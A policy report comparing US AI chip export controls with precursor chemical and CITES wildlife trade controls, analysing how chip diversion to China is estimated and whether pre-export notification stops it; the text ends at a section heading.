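# Lessons for tracking AI chips from precursor chemical and endangered species trade controls

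## What are the three control systems, and why compare them?

AI chips are the processors that companies use to train and run large AI models. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted their export to China and some other countries, hoping to slow Chinese military and frontier AI work while preserving the very large legal trade in the same chips. The weak point of any such control is diversion, the movement of goods from a legal channel to a forbidden user, place or use. For example, an operator in Japan can legally buy a server that a firm in Shenzhen cannot, and the server is no different if it later moves to Shenzhen.

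Governments have dealt with versions of this problem for decades in two other trades. They monitor trade in precursor chemicals under a 1988 United Nations drug convention. These chemicals are used to make illegal drugs and, in much larger amounts, ordinary products. Governments also issue permits for trade in wild animals and plants under CITES, the 1973 Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species. In both cases, legal and illegal trade exist side by side, and the goods often look exactly the same.

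### Drug precursors

Acetic anhydride shows why a ban would not work. Heroin makers need it, but so do makers of cellulose acetate, the material in cigarette filters, who use vastly more. Article 12 of the 1988 convention therefore allows the trade but requires governments to monitor it. Agencia Tributaria, the Spanish tax and customs authority, publishes the full text on its *International regulations* page.

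The article covers chemicals on two lists. Table I holds mostly substances that become part of the drug itself, such as ephedrine and acetic anhydride. Table II holds mostly solvents and acids with large industrial uses, such as toluene and hydrochloric acid. A chemical on either list is "scheduled". Any party to the convention can propose an addition, as can the International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), the UN treaty body that monitors precursor controls. The INCB assesses whether illicit drug makers use the chemical frequently and whether the resulting drug problem is serious enough to call for international action. It also has to weigh how much legitimate industry depends on the chemical, and how easily industry or illicit drug makers could switch to another. The Commission on Narcotic Drugs, a UN body of 53 member states, then decides by a two-thirds majority, and the listing takes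 full effect 180 days after the UN informs the parties.

The duties that follow are firmer at the border than at home. For domestic manufacture and distribution, states must take whatever measures they "deem appropriate", and the article only suggests some: licences for firms and premises, permits for their operations, limits on stockpiles. For international trade the obligations are specific. Each state must

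- run a system for spotting suspicious transactions, with manufacturers and traders reporting suspicious orders to the authorities;
- provide for seizure where there is sufficient evidence that a shipment is meant for illicit drug manufacture;
- warn the other governments concerned when it has reason to believe the same;
- require invoices, manifests and shipping papers to name the chemical, the quantity, the exporter and the importer, and make sure that firms keep those papers for at least two years.

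Table I chemicals also require a pre-export notification. Before a shipment leaves, the exporting government tells the importing government who is sending and receiving it, what it is and how much, and when and where it should arrive. The exporting government must send this notification only to countries that have formally requested it through the UN Secretary-General.

Article 12 does not require a licence for each shipment, although it lets states adopt stricter rules and many do. A shipment of acetic anhydride is treated as lawful unless someone has grounds to suspect otherwise. Every year states must tell the INCB what they seized, which unlisted chemicals turned up in drug manufacture, and how traffickers obtained their supplies. They do not have to report how much they legally traded, which is needed to estimate the share diverted. The article also exempts medicines and other preparations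 from which nobody could easily recover a listed chemical.

### Endangered species

Under CITES, by contrast, international trade in a listed species is illegal without the right documents, and each consignment needs its own. The treaty's three appendices list more than 40,000 species, most of them plants, and the documents required depend on the species' appendix.

Appendix I covers species threatened with extinction, such as tigers and great apes. A shipment needs both an export permit and an import permit, and the importing state may grant the import permit only if the purpose is not primarily commercial, which in effect bans ordinary commercial trade in wild specimens. Appendix II covers the great majority of listed species. It includes species that are not necessarily in danger now but could be if trade were unregulated, and species that inspectors would struggle to tell apart from them.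 The treaty requires only an export permit for these species, though some importers, including the European Union, also require an import permit. Appendix III covers species that a single country protects at home and wants other countries to help protect. Shipments from that country need an export permit, while shipments of the same species from elsewhere need only a certificate of origin.

An export permit for a species listed in Appendix I or II requires two findings from two different bodies. The exporting country's Management Authority, usually a ministry or wildlife agency, must make a legal acquisition finding, which establishes that nobody obtained the specimen in breach of that country's conservation laws. The Scientific Authority must make a non-detriment finding, which advises that the export will not harm the survival of the species. An Appendix III permit requires only the legal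 acquisition finding. If the specimen is later sent on to a third country, the country re-exporting it issues a re-export certificate confirming that it was imported under the treaty's rules.

Both findings concern how someone took the animal or plant and how that affects the wild population. For an Appendix II species, neither concerns the buyer. That is reasonable for wildlife, where most of the damage happens before the goods reach a port. CITES is therefore a poor model for predicting what a buyer will do, but a rather good one for studying what happens when a customs officer has to trust a document about events in another country.

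### US chip controls

The chip controls are not based on a treaty. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them under a 2018 statute and can change them without prior public comment. Most of the controlled chips are made in Taiwan. US law applies to them through the foreign direct product rule, which covers certain goods that foreign factories make with US technology or equipment.

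The October 2022 rules required licences for advanced chips bound for China and for items going into Chinese supercomputers, and they also restricted chipmaking equipment. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) kept the China-wide requirement and closed loopholes in it, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. Since November 2023, a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China has also needed a licence wherever in the world it takes delivery. BIS had to remind exporters of this in May 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. Exporters were confused because of BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, a January 2025 rule that would have extended chip licensing worldwide in tiers. The Trump administration announced in May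 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, and exporters spent the next eighteen months unsure which parts of it still applied.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) grades chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. Nvidia's H100, the usual unit for adding up different chips, does about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or roughly 15,800. As of December 2026, under the *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS considers applications to export chips to China case by case if the chips have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify for this review. BIS presumes denial for anything faster, including Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation.

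For case-by-case review, the applicant must certify that the sale will not delay American orders or divert foundry capacity from American users, and that total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what US customers have received. The Chinese recipient must screen its own customers, and the applicant must list any remote users that are based in, or have a parent company in, China or seven other places. An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample from each shipment.

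The laboratory confirms that the chips match the specifications in the licence application, but it cannot show where they will be a year later. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, judge that verifying end use inside China is structurally very difficult, because buyers can redirect chips after import and shell companies can hide who benefits. They also explain that the relaxed policy applies only to exports from the United States, so an H200 made in Taiwan must first fly to America, incur a 25 per cent tariff and pass the test before it leaves for China. A chip sent straight from Taiwan to China would face the presumption of denial.

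BIS approved more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China between December 2025 and May 2026, according to congressional records covered in EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), but the records label these entries "Approved, not shipped". The main obstacle by then was Beijing, which wants its companies to buy Chinese chips. In August, James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that China had begun to admit a limited number under its own import licences, while most of each buyer's American allowance had to stay outside the mainland.

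By November the trade had stalled again. *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October and then stopped shipping. It also cites a Reuters report that around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting entry to the mainland. These figures are hard to reconcile, even though they cover the licensed trade, where data should be easiest to get. At roughly $30,000 each, 600,000 chips would be worth about $18 billion, more than seven times the quarter's licensed sales. Perhaps Nvidia booked most of that stock earlier or has not booked it yet; otherwise one of the counts is wrong.

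A licence for an H200 remains legally possible in December 2026, but a licence for anything better is very unlikely. Nvidia has no current plans to ship either the H200 or a better chip.

The newest rule deals with computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Since 2009, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had held that selling remote access to a computer was not an export, as Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains. A Chinese firm could therefore lawfully rent, in a third country, chips that it could not lawfully buy. BIS announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that it was bringing remote access into line with the controls on physical shipment.

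Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the rule. From 19 November 2026, a seller needs a licence for chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or parents in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. That equals about 760 H100s (at 15,800 TPP each), a small cluster by current standards. The requirement also covers later changes of use, and data centres already above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. Separately, most chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence because BIS sees a diversion risk there. Buyers with a US headquarters or parent are exempt, provided the seller meets reporting requirements. The rule also formally repealed most of the 2025 framework.

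### From designer to user

A chip changes hands many times before anyone switches it on. Nvidia or AMD designs it. TSMC, a Taiwanese company and the world's largest contract chipmaker, fabricates the silicon, and either TSMC or a specialist packaging firm joins it to memory. Server makers such as Dell, Supermicro and Foxconn then build the finished modules into servers, often eight to a machine, or into cabinets like Nvidia's current 72-chip Vera Rubin system. Large cloud companies tend to buy directly from the server makers. Smaller buyers, such as companies, universities and local data centres, buy from resellers, who are supplied by distributors. The final buyer may rent the machine out, in which case none of the earlier sellers has dealt with the person using the chip.

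US law covers re-exports of AI chips and transfers within a foreign country as well as the first export, but much less information is available about these later transactions. A chip's designer knows its direct customers, but it doesn't automatically learn of a sale from a Singaporean distributor to a reseller's client, and BIS has no register that would show one. Proposals to register chips or confirm their location after sale, such as the Chip Security Act, are meant to fill that gap.

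Only a few factories make AI chips, so a complete list of new chips could in principle begin there. Wildlife trade starts with innumerable hunters, fishers and farms, then narrows to a limited number of ports and permit offices. The supply chains for most precursors don't narrow at any point.

### O'Keefe's question

In 2022 Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI governance, asked which existing or historical systems resemble "stock and flow accounting" for chips. He meant a system in which holders declare to a regulator, accurately and in real time, who has which uniquely numbered chip, with penalties for undeclared or unauthorised transfers. The stock is what each party holds, and the flow is what moves between them. He had already thought of fissile material, firearms, certain financial instruments, cars and real estate. He said an ideal analogy would have many of these traits: the thing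 tracked is a physical object, is economically important and has both harmful and harmless uses, and owners must register it and any transfer of it or face a penalty. The one person who answered suggested the accounting for chemical weapons and their ingredients, which falls under a separate treaty system from the drug convention.

Precursors have the first three traits but lack the fourth. Governments may license the firms that handle acetic anhydride, and those firms keep paperwork, but no international record shows who owns each drum. States must punish people who knowingly supply drug makers, but that penalty is for trafficking, not for failing to register. CITES fits somewhat less well. Its goods are physical and some are valuable, but a legal python skin differs from an illegal one in origin, and neither has much harmful use. Ownership registers exist only for special cases. On O'Keefe's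 own test, cars and firearms look like better models than either system.

Precursor and wildlife controls are still worth studying, although they are the weaker matches. People register cars and houses partly because registration protects their ownership, and a buyer who doesn't register may lose the property. Someone diverting chips gains nothing from registering them and has good reason to avoid it, as does a heroin laboratory's supplier or an ivory dealer. Cars and houses also mostly stay under one country's law, whereas precursors, wildlife and chips cross borders between governments that share little data and may not trust each other. Finally, the current chip regime controls shipments but doesn't track who holds the chips afterwards. CITES and the precursor system work the same way and are decades older, so their record is probably the better guide to how much permits and notices can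 achieve before a register becomes necessary.

No published study appears to compare precursor controls, CITES and chip controls directly. Anyone drawing lessons from one for another has to rely on separate evidence about each and account for how much the goods differ. The table sets out the main differences. Its figures for chemicals and wildlife are rough orders of magnitude. For chips, the best single indicator of scale is the $107.6 billion in data centre revenue that Nvidia reported for the quarter to 25 October 2026, although this includes networking equipment and sales inside the United States.

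| Trait | Scheduled precursors | CITES-listed species | AI chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of producers | Many firms in many countries; fewer for some chemicals, such as ephedrine | Innumerable hunters, fishers, loggers and farms | A handful of designers; TSMC makes most advanced chips |
| Unit value | A dollar or two a kilogram for acetic anhydride; much more for ephedrine | A few dollars for a common orchid; tens of thousands for some rare live animals | Tens of thousands of dollars per chip |
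| Identity of each unit | None; batches mix freely | Usually none; some skins, birds and live animals carry tags, rings or microchips | A serial number on each unit |
| Used up? | Yes, mostly | Food and medicine yes; ivory, timber and live animals no | No; a chip works for years |
| Ease of concealment | Easy to mislabel, bulky by the tonne | From seeds and powders to whole logs; many lookalikes | Easy for loose chips or boards; hard for a running cluster, which needs heavy power and cooling |
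| Size of the legal trade | No single total; world output of sulphuric acid alone is hundreds of millions of tonnes a year | About a million trade records a year | $107.6 billion in one quarter for Nvidia alone |
| Does the destination state also forbid the diversion? | Yes, almost everywhere | Yes on paper in nearly all member states | Not in China, as a breach of US rules |

Because chips are durable, diverted ones cause a longer-lasting problem than diverted chemicals, but they can also be traced later. A diverted drum of acetic anhydride is used up within weeks, so stopping next month's drum still reduces next month's heroin. A diverted chip keeps working, so the forbidden stock grows even if the yearly leak stays flat. But the chip also still exists, with its serial number, and an investigator could in principle find it three years later, which is impossible with a consumed chemical.

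The most serious difference is probably whether the destination country wants to stop the shipment. A government notified of a suspicious ephedrine shipment usually has its own reasons to stop it, since the drug laboratory would be breaking its laws too. China has no law against a Chinese company acquiring chips in breach of American rules, and for most of the time since 2022 it had a strong incentive to let them in. China's 2026 import limits complicate this a little, because an H200 that arrives without Beijing's approval may now break both countries' rules. But Beijing set those limits to promote its own chipmakers and can lift them at any time. The limits also give it no reason to tell Washington what its customs officers find.

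## How much is diverted, and how is that estimated?

Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, estimates how many chips are smuggled into China. By the central estimate in its *Diversion and resale* (2026), smuggled chips made up roughly a third of the AI computing power in China at the end of 2025. Epoch AI also calculates that the same chips amounted to only about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power. The global share is more relevant to Nvidia, which sells worldwide and has dismissed chip smuggling as "a drop in the bucket", as Tom's Hardware reported in *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. China's share matters more to a government trying to limit the country's AI computing power.

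### Leakage, source and detection

People often confuse three ratios when they argue about how well a control works. The leakage rate is the share of legal trade that is diverted. The source share is the share of the illegal supply that was diverted from legal trade. The detection rate is the share of diversion that authorities or journalists discover.

The leakage rate, source share and detection rate can differ widely. Suppose the world legally trades a million tonnes of a chemical each year, traffickers divert 1,000 tonnes and have no other source, and police find 100 tonnes of that. The leakage rate is 0.1 per cent of legal trade, the source share is 100 per cent of traffickers' supply, and the detection rate is 10 per cent of the diverted amount. An official could truthfully say that 99.9 per cent of the legal trade is clean, even though traffickers get their entire supply from it.

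Officials normally know only two of these quantities, the million tonnes and the 100. Dividing the second by the first gives 0.01 per cent, which is the leakage rate multiplied by the detection rate (0.1 per cent × 10 per cent). That figure would double if traffickers diverted twice as much, or if police found twice the share of what was diverted.

### Medicines and precursors

The INCB's best-known claim about diversion concerns medicines. In February 2026, it announced that diversion of legally produced controlled substances is "very low" and that diversion of psychotropic substances has "virtually stopped" (UN Information Service, *International cooperation through the drug control conventions has helped people across the globe*, 2026). It credited a system of estimates and assessments, in which governments tell the INCB how much of each medicine their country needs. The system covers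 narcotic drugs such as morphine and psychotropic substances such as diazepam. *UN drug alert stops shipment* (Mishra, 2026) accordingly applies "very low" to narcotic drugs, although it wrongly lists heroin as a psychotropic substance.

The INCB did not extend the claim to precursors. Governments send it voluntary estimates of how much they need of a few precursors, including ephedrine, but the 1988 convention has no binding system of estimates like the one for medicines. "Very low" also refers only to the share of the legal supply that is diverted. Most street heroin is made from illicitly grown poppies, so it could stay plentiful even if hospitals and drug companies lost almost no morphine.

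For precursors, the INCB publishes how much trade it monitors and how much diversion it helps stop. Its online system for pre-export notifications covered nearly 28,000 shipments in 2024, totalling 32,000 tons and 5 billion litres, according to an INCB presentation. The INCB (2025) told the UN's Economic and Social Council that a separate system for sharing information about incidents had prevented the diversion of 2,600 tons and 500,000 litres.

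Dividing the second pair of numbers by the first does not give a leakage rate. The result is 8 per cent by weight and 0.01 per cent by volume, and this 800-fold difference is itself a reason not to rely on either figure. Traffickers never got the chemicals that authorities stopped, and nobody counted what got through. The incident system also includes finds at illicit laboratories, which may have nothing to do with the international shipments in the first pair.

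Analysts can estimate diversion by working backwards from the drugs. If they know how much heroin the world produces and how much acetic anhydride each tonne requires, they can estimate how much acetic anhydride heroin makers obtained. Traffickers rarely make the chemical themselves, so nearly all of it must have been diverted from legal supply. Dividing this estimate by legal production gives a leakage rate, and dividing seizures by the estimate gives a rough interception rate.

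The method's weak point is the conversion between amounts of precursor and amounts of drug. When authorities stopped 3 tons of a fentanyl ingredient in March 2025, the INCB estimated that it would have made between 1.4 and 3.3 tons of fentanyl. The high estimate is more than double the low one, even though the size of the shipment was known. Uncertainty about how much of a drug the world's laboratories produce widens the range further. The method also fails when drug makers switch to designer precursors, which are chemically similar to listed precursors but are not listed themselves. A fall in diversion of listed precursors may therefore mean only that traffickers are using unlisted ones. The INCB (2026) warns in its latest annual report that criminal groups exploit regulatory gaps and the wide availability of dual-use chemicals.

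### Wildlife seizures

The *World Wildlife Crime Report 2024*, from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), has the largest collection of wildlife seizure records. It covers more than 140,000 seizures in 162 countries and territories from 2015 to 2021. Officers seized about 13 million individual items, plus more than 16,000 tons of goods recorded by weight. These came from around 4,000 species, most of them listed under CITES.

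Seizure records are good evidence that a species is being traded illegally, and of which goods traffickers prefer and which routes some of them use, but they are poor evidence of how much illegal trade there is. A country whose customs officers are diligent and report every seizure can look like a smuggling hub, while a country that never inspects containers can appear to have no smuggling. One very large seizure can also make it look as if the trend changed that year.

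Most of the seized goods also weren't diverted from legal trade. A poached pangolin, for example, was never in it. When wildlife goods move between legal and illegal trade, it is usually because poachers and dealers bring illegal goods into the legal trade under false or misused permits. A regulator would want to know what share of apparently legal shipments have an illegal origin, and seizures made for lack of a permit provide almost no information about that.

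The UN's *Sustainable Development Goals Report 2024* put seizures at about 1.4 to 1.9 per cent of global wildlife trade in 2020 and 2021, the highest level in the series. This share has the same defect as the 0.01 per cent in the chemical example, because more trafficking and more enforcement both raise it. The pandemic may also have raised it in those years by shrinking legal trade.

Ivory analysts can partly correct seizure counts for differences in enforcement and reporting. *Dissecting the Illegal Ivory Trade* (Underwood, Burn and Milliken, 2013) used indicators of each country's enforcement effort to estimate how likely it was to make and report a seizure, then adjusted the counts accordingly. The resulting index rises and falls with smuggling, so it can show that the trade has doubled but not how many tonnes were traded.

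### Epoch AI's estimate for chips

There is no official estimate of how many AI chips are diverted, but of the three trades, chips have the most explicit unofficial one. Epoch AI estimated how much computing power smugglers had physically moved into China by the end of 2025, excluding chips abroad that Chinese companies rent. Every smuggled chip has to leave legal trade outside China and then reach a buyer inside, so Epoch estimated the total in two ways, once from the chips leaving legal trade and once from the chips reaching buyers.

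The count of diverted chips covers twelve cases from 2024 and 2025, drawn from indictments and news investigations, and leaves out attempts known to have failed. Together the cases involve about 157,000 chips, with the computing power of about 282,000 H100s (a newer B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s). The smallest case involves a college student with six chips. The two largest, involving the server maker Super Micro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, account for 89 per cent of the computing power.

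Epoch discounted these allegations because courts have not yet ruled on most of them and some of the chips may never have reached China. It assumed that reporting is about 80 per cent accurate overall, with a 90 per cent interval of 61 to 94 per cent, and set separate ranges for the two largest cases. For Super Micro, it assumed that between half and all of the alleged $2.5 billion in servers went to China, although prosecutors explicitly claimed this for only $510 million. For Megaspeed, the range was from none to all of the 50,000 chips that Nvidia could not find in an audit.

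Next, Epoch divided the result by a detection rate to account for undiscovered smuggling. It gives two versions of this rate. The main text has a median of 25 per cent and a 90 per cent interval of 10 to 80 per cent, while a note has a median of 24.5 per cent and an interval of 10 to 60 per cent. The medians are practically the same, but the difference in upper limits affects the low end of the smuggling estimate, because a higher detection rate implies less undiscovered smuggling.

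The table shows how much depends on this number. The middle column gives the figures as alleged. The last column applies a rough version of Epoch's discounts. It adds three quarters of the Super Micro total, half of Megaspeed's and all of the rest, then multiplies the sum by 80 per cent, which leaves about 153,000.

| Detection rate | Total implied by 282,000 alleged | Total implied by about 153,000 after discounts |
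| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 350,000 | 190,000 |
| 60% | 470,000 | 255,000 |
| 25% | 1.1 million | 610,000 |
| 10% | 2.8 million | 1.5 million |

At Epoch's median detection rate, the raw allegations imply 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch's published median is lower, at 660,000, because the discounts cut the starting figure nearly in half. Epoch's full simulation, which repeatedly draws each input at random from its range, gives a median of about 530,000 from the diversion end, with a 90 per cent interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

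Estimating diversion from resale doesn't require a detection rate of this kind. Chinese law doesn't forbid selling these chips, so dealers advertise, and reporters for the *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Times* each found between 70 and 100 of them in 2024. Epoch multiplied a number of dealers (38 to 150 in 2024, 20 to 200 in 2025) by a yearly volume for each (204 to 12,000 chips). It used a higher upper limit on volume for the months in 2025 when the US government blocked sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China. It then scaled the result up, assuming that about 82 per cent of smuggled chips pass through such dealers. The median estimate was about 700,000 chips, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

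Epoch combined the two estimates by averaging their simulated draws, giving more weight to the diversion estimate. The combined median is 660,000, with an interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Despite the weighting, the median is closer to the higher estimate because both distributions have long upper tails, and averaging them raises the median.

Averaging also narrows the interval, probably by too much, because the diversion and resale estimates are not independent. Five of the twelve diversion cases also appear in the resale evidence, and Epoch acknowledges that some of the dealers' stock may be the Super Micro servers. If a newspaper exaggerated the trade, both estimates would be too high.

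Analysts disagree about whether the known cases set a minimum for the amount diverted. Jacob Feldgoise, who studies chip tracking at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said they do in an interview with Tavenner (2026) for *Should We Track AI Chips?*. Epoch describes its case total as neither a floor nor a ceiling because some allegations may be false, and its view is more convincing. But Epoch also calls it "almost certain" that the true total exceeds 300,000, which is hard to reconcile with an interval that leaves about a 5 per cent chance of a total below 290,000.

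Of the three ratios, the source share is 100 per cent for chips, because nobody manufactures illicit H100s and every smuggled one came from legal trade. The leakage rate is about 3 per cent if 660,000 of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that the leading designers have supplied were diverted. Alleged cases alone come to 1.4 per cent of that supply, about the same as the UN's ratio for wildlife. Neither of these last two figures can be used to estimate total diversion without a detection rate.

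### What newer cases do to the estimate

Two cases supply 89 per cent of the evidence, so one news story can change the estimate a lot. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that Nvidia has since said it found "substantially" all of Megaspeed's missing chips in further warehouses. If that is right and Megaspeed's contribution falls to zero, the rough calculation above drops from 610,000 to about 430,000. The US government seems unpersuaded. *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) reports that BIS moved to blacklist Megaspeed in November 2026, citing a "significant risk" of diversion rather than a finding that chips had reached China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

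However, The Information alleged a larger diversion in November 2026, in an investigation of the ties between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a Megaspeed executive, Alice Huang. It said a network linked to Alice Huang had handled at least $7.5 billion worth of chips. According to Tom's Hardware's account of the investigation, the network moved 240,000 banned chips into China, mostly H100s and H200s. But EconoTimes' *Nvidia chips worth at least $7.5 billion reach China, YTN reports* (2026) notes that the $7.5 billion covers chips or access to their computing power, and that it's unclear how much physically reached China. Grunewald adds that the overlap with Megaspeed's own purchases is also unclear.

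If the whole 240,000 were real, new and shipped by the end of 2025, the alleged total would rise to about 520,000. The detection rate would then be higher than 25 per cent, because investigators would have found a larger share of all diversion, but nobody knows how much higher. Dividing 520,000 by 25 per cent would wrongly give 2.1 million, well above Epoch's upper bound.

### Do the other estimates confirm it?

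Two other groups have published totals. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, covers only 2024. CNAS simulated two routes, one in which shell companies re-export small lots bought from resellers and another in which sham cloud providers buy in bulk and send some of the chips on. The median estimate was 140,000 chips, and the range was 10,000 to several hundred thousand. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, adds an estimate for 2025.

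All figures in the table are medians in H100-equivalents, with 90 per cent intervals in brackets. The CNAS row uses Epoch's conversion, which is lower than the chip count because CNAS assumed that about a third of the chips were older A100s. ChinaTalk counted each of CNAS's chips as one H100.

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Total through 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | Not covered | Not covered |
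| ChinaTalk | 140,000, taken from CNAS | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 660,000 (290,000–1.6 million) |

The estimates agree fairly well, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because they share sources. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS, Epoch based the resale part of its model largely on CNAS's work, and all three groups relied on many of the same newspaper stories. ChinaTalk raised its 2025 median from 240,000 to 312,000 because of the Super Micro news alone. Epoch's 2025 figure is higher partly because Epoch estimated more chips (280,000, against ChinaTalk's 216,000) and partly because it assumed that a larger share were powerful Blackwell models.

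One independent check supports ChinaTalk's estimate of China's total computing power but barely tests its estimate of smuggling. ChinaTalk estimated that all the computing power available to China, including rented chips abroad, was about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. A colleague separately estimated the total from the needs of Chinese AI models and reached nearly the same number. But smuggled chips are only about a sixth of that total. If smuggling were twice ChinaTalk's estimate, the total would rise to about 3.3 million, still well within its range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

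CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. From these, it estimated a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though it called the data patchy and likely unreliable. Dealers may list chips they don't have, or list the same chips twice.

Trade records depend less on newspaper reports, but they capture only part of the flow. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) found a large gap between Malaysia's and China's records. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) found 50 diverted shipments in open records, worth about $13.4 million. That is about 0.5% of the value alleged in the Super Micro case, and Kondi says it almost certainly understates the total.

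### Is chip diversion more like fraud or drug smuggling?

Much depends on the detection rate, which Epoch puts at 25 per cent. Epoch says that detection rates of 25 per cent for tax evasion and 33 per cent for corporate fraud influenced this figure. It considers these crimes closer to chip diversion than drug smuggling is, because chip diversion involves financial fraud. It also argues that catching a repeat offender exposes earlier deals.

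Seizure figures for drugs and wildlife would give too low an estimate of how much chip diversion eventually comes to light, because they mostly measure interception. Customs officers who miss a shipment of cocaine seldom learn about it later, but investigators who catch a company diverting servers can go back through years of orders, invoices and serial numbers. The Super Micro charges, for example, cover many servers that had already gone.

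The borrowed numbers are harder to defend. The 33 per cent matches a result in Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023). *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* estimates that only about a third of corporate frauds surface in normal times, and treats that figure as an upper limit. It compares other companies with former clients of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, whose existing frauds came to light under the intense scrutiny that followed the firm's collapse in 2002. Tax agencies can make a similar estimate by auditing random samples of returns. Chip investigators have had neither a comparable event nor a random sample to work from.

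The fraud figure is also a share of companies, whereas Epoch needs a share of computing power. If big schemes are easier to discover than small ones, the share discovered will be higher by volume than by case. Timing has the opposite effect, because frauds often take years to surface and chips smuggled in December 2025 had only four months to be discovered before Epoch published. Epoch mentions the long gap between BIS holding shipments to Super Micro's customer and prosecutors making the case public.

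CNAS reports that some chip sellers simply relabelled shipments as tea or toys, which leaves far fewer records than a sham cloud company does. It would therefore make sense to use the fraud rate for the big schemes and a lower one for the small trade. With the discounted figures above, a 33 per cent rate for Super Micro and Megaspeed and a 10 per cent rate for everything else gives a total of about 630,000, almost the same as a uniform 25 per cent rate. But the small trade's share of the total rises from 16 per cent to 38 per cent. This change leaves Epoch's median roughly intact but weakens the case for concentrating enforcement on a few giant buyers.

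Precursor diversion would be a closer comparison than cocaine or tax evasion, because a front company orders the chemical from a legitimate manufacturer and lies about its use, much as a sham cloud provider does with chips. However, nobody appears to have published a detection rate for precursor diversion, and the chemical is usually gone by the time anyone audits the buyer.

Diversion is easier to estimate for chips, because they last for years and carry serial numbers. BIS could choose foreign buyers at random, whether or not it suspects them, and try to locate every chip they had bought. The share that had gone to forbidden users would be a direct estimate of the leakage rate. Comparing that estimate with the known cases would give the first measured detection rate in any of the three systems.

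## Does notice before shipment stop diversion?

Pre-export notification gives governments a chance to stop diversion before the goods ship, whereas audits of past buyers can detect it only afterward. Such notification is the main international check on precursors, and proposals to make chip sellers notify BIS have the same aim.

### From the exporter to the importing government

Suppose a European company gets an overseas order for half a ton of ephedrine. It applies to its own government for permission to export. The European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 111/2005* (2005) requires the application to give the parties, the goods, the timing and, where known, the route. The application must also name any other firm involved and the "ultimate consignee", who takes delivery. Officials then send these details to the destination country, usually through PEN Online, a platform that the INCB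 launched in March 2006 and that only national authorities can use.

Officials in the destination country can check things that the exporting government can't easily see, such as whether the import permit is real and whether the buyer has a factory. They can ask questions or object. The EU gives them 15 working days to reply, after which the exporting country may authorise the shipment if it has received no warning. Australian exporters must file at least five working days before export, according to the Office of Drug Control's *Pre-export notification (PEN) for a precursor substance* (2026), so the importing government may have less than a week to reply.

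Under the EU rule, the goods can ship if the importing country doesn't reply. This keeps lawful trade moving when a foreign ministry is slow, but it treats a government that checked the order and found nothing wrong the same as one that never opened the notice. The INCB's *Precursor and chemical trends in illicit drug manufacturing* (2025) counts about 500,000 notices since 2006, of which recipients viewed 85 per cent, leaving roughly 75,000 unread. The problem is worst in Africa, where some registered authorities don't regularly check their notices.

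A notice can also be accurate without identifying the end user. The EU regulation states that the end user may be someone other than the ultimate consignee.

By November 2024, 169 countries and territories had access to the platform and 145 were using it almost daily, according to the INCB's *Precursors* (2025). Over the preceding year, 65 exporting countries had sent about 34,400 notices. Mishra's *UN drug alert stops shipment* reports notices for more than 34,000 planned shipments in 2025. But only 122 governments had made the formal request that obliges exporting countries to notify them. Most of those that had not are in Africa and Oceania.

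Importing governments objected to 8 per cent of the notices in the year to November 2024, up from 5 per cent the year before. Most of these objections, about 2,750 in total, were for administrative reasons, and most of those shipments later went ahead after no evidence of a crime was found, so the total is not a count of attempted diversions. But a clerical error and a fraud can look the same at first. In May 2024, Kenya objected to 500 kilograms of pseudoephedrine from India, saying that the importer had no import permit. The importer could have been careless or fake, and Indian authorities opened an investigation to find out which.

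### One shipment stopped, one lost

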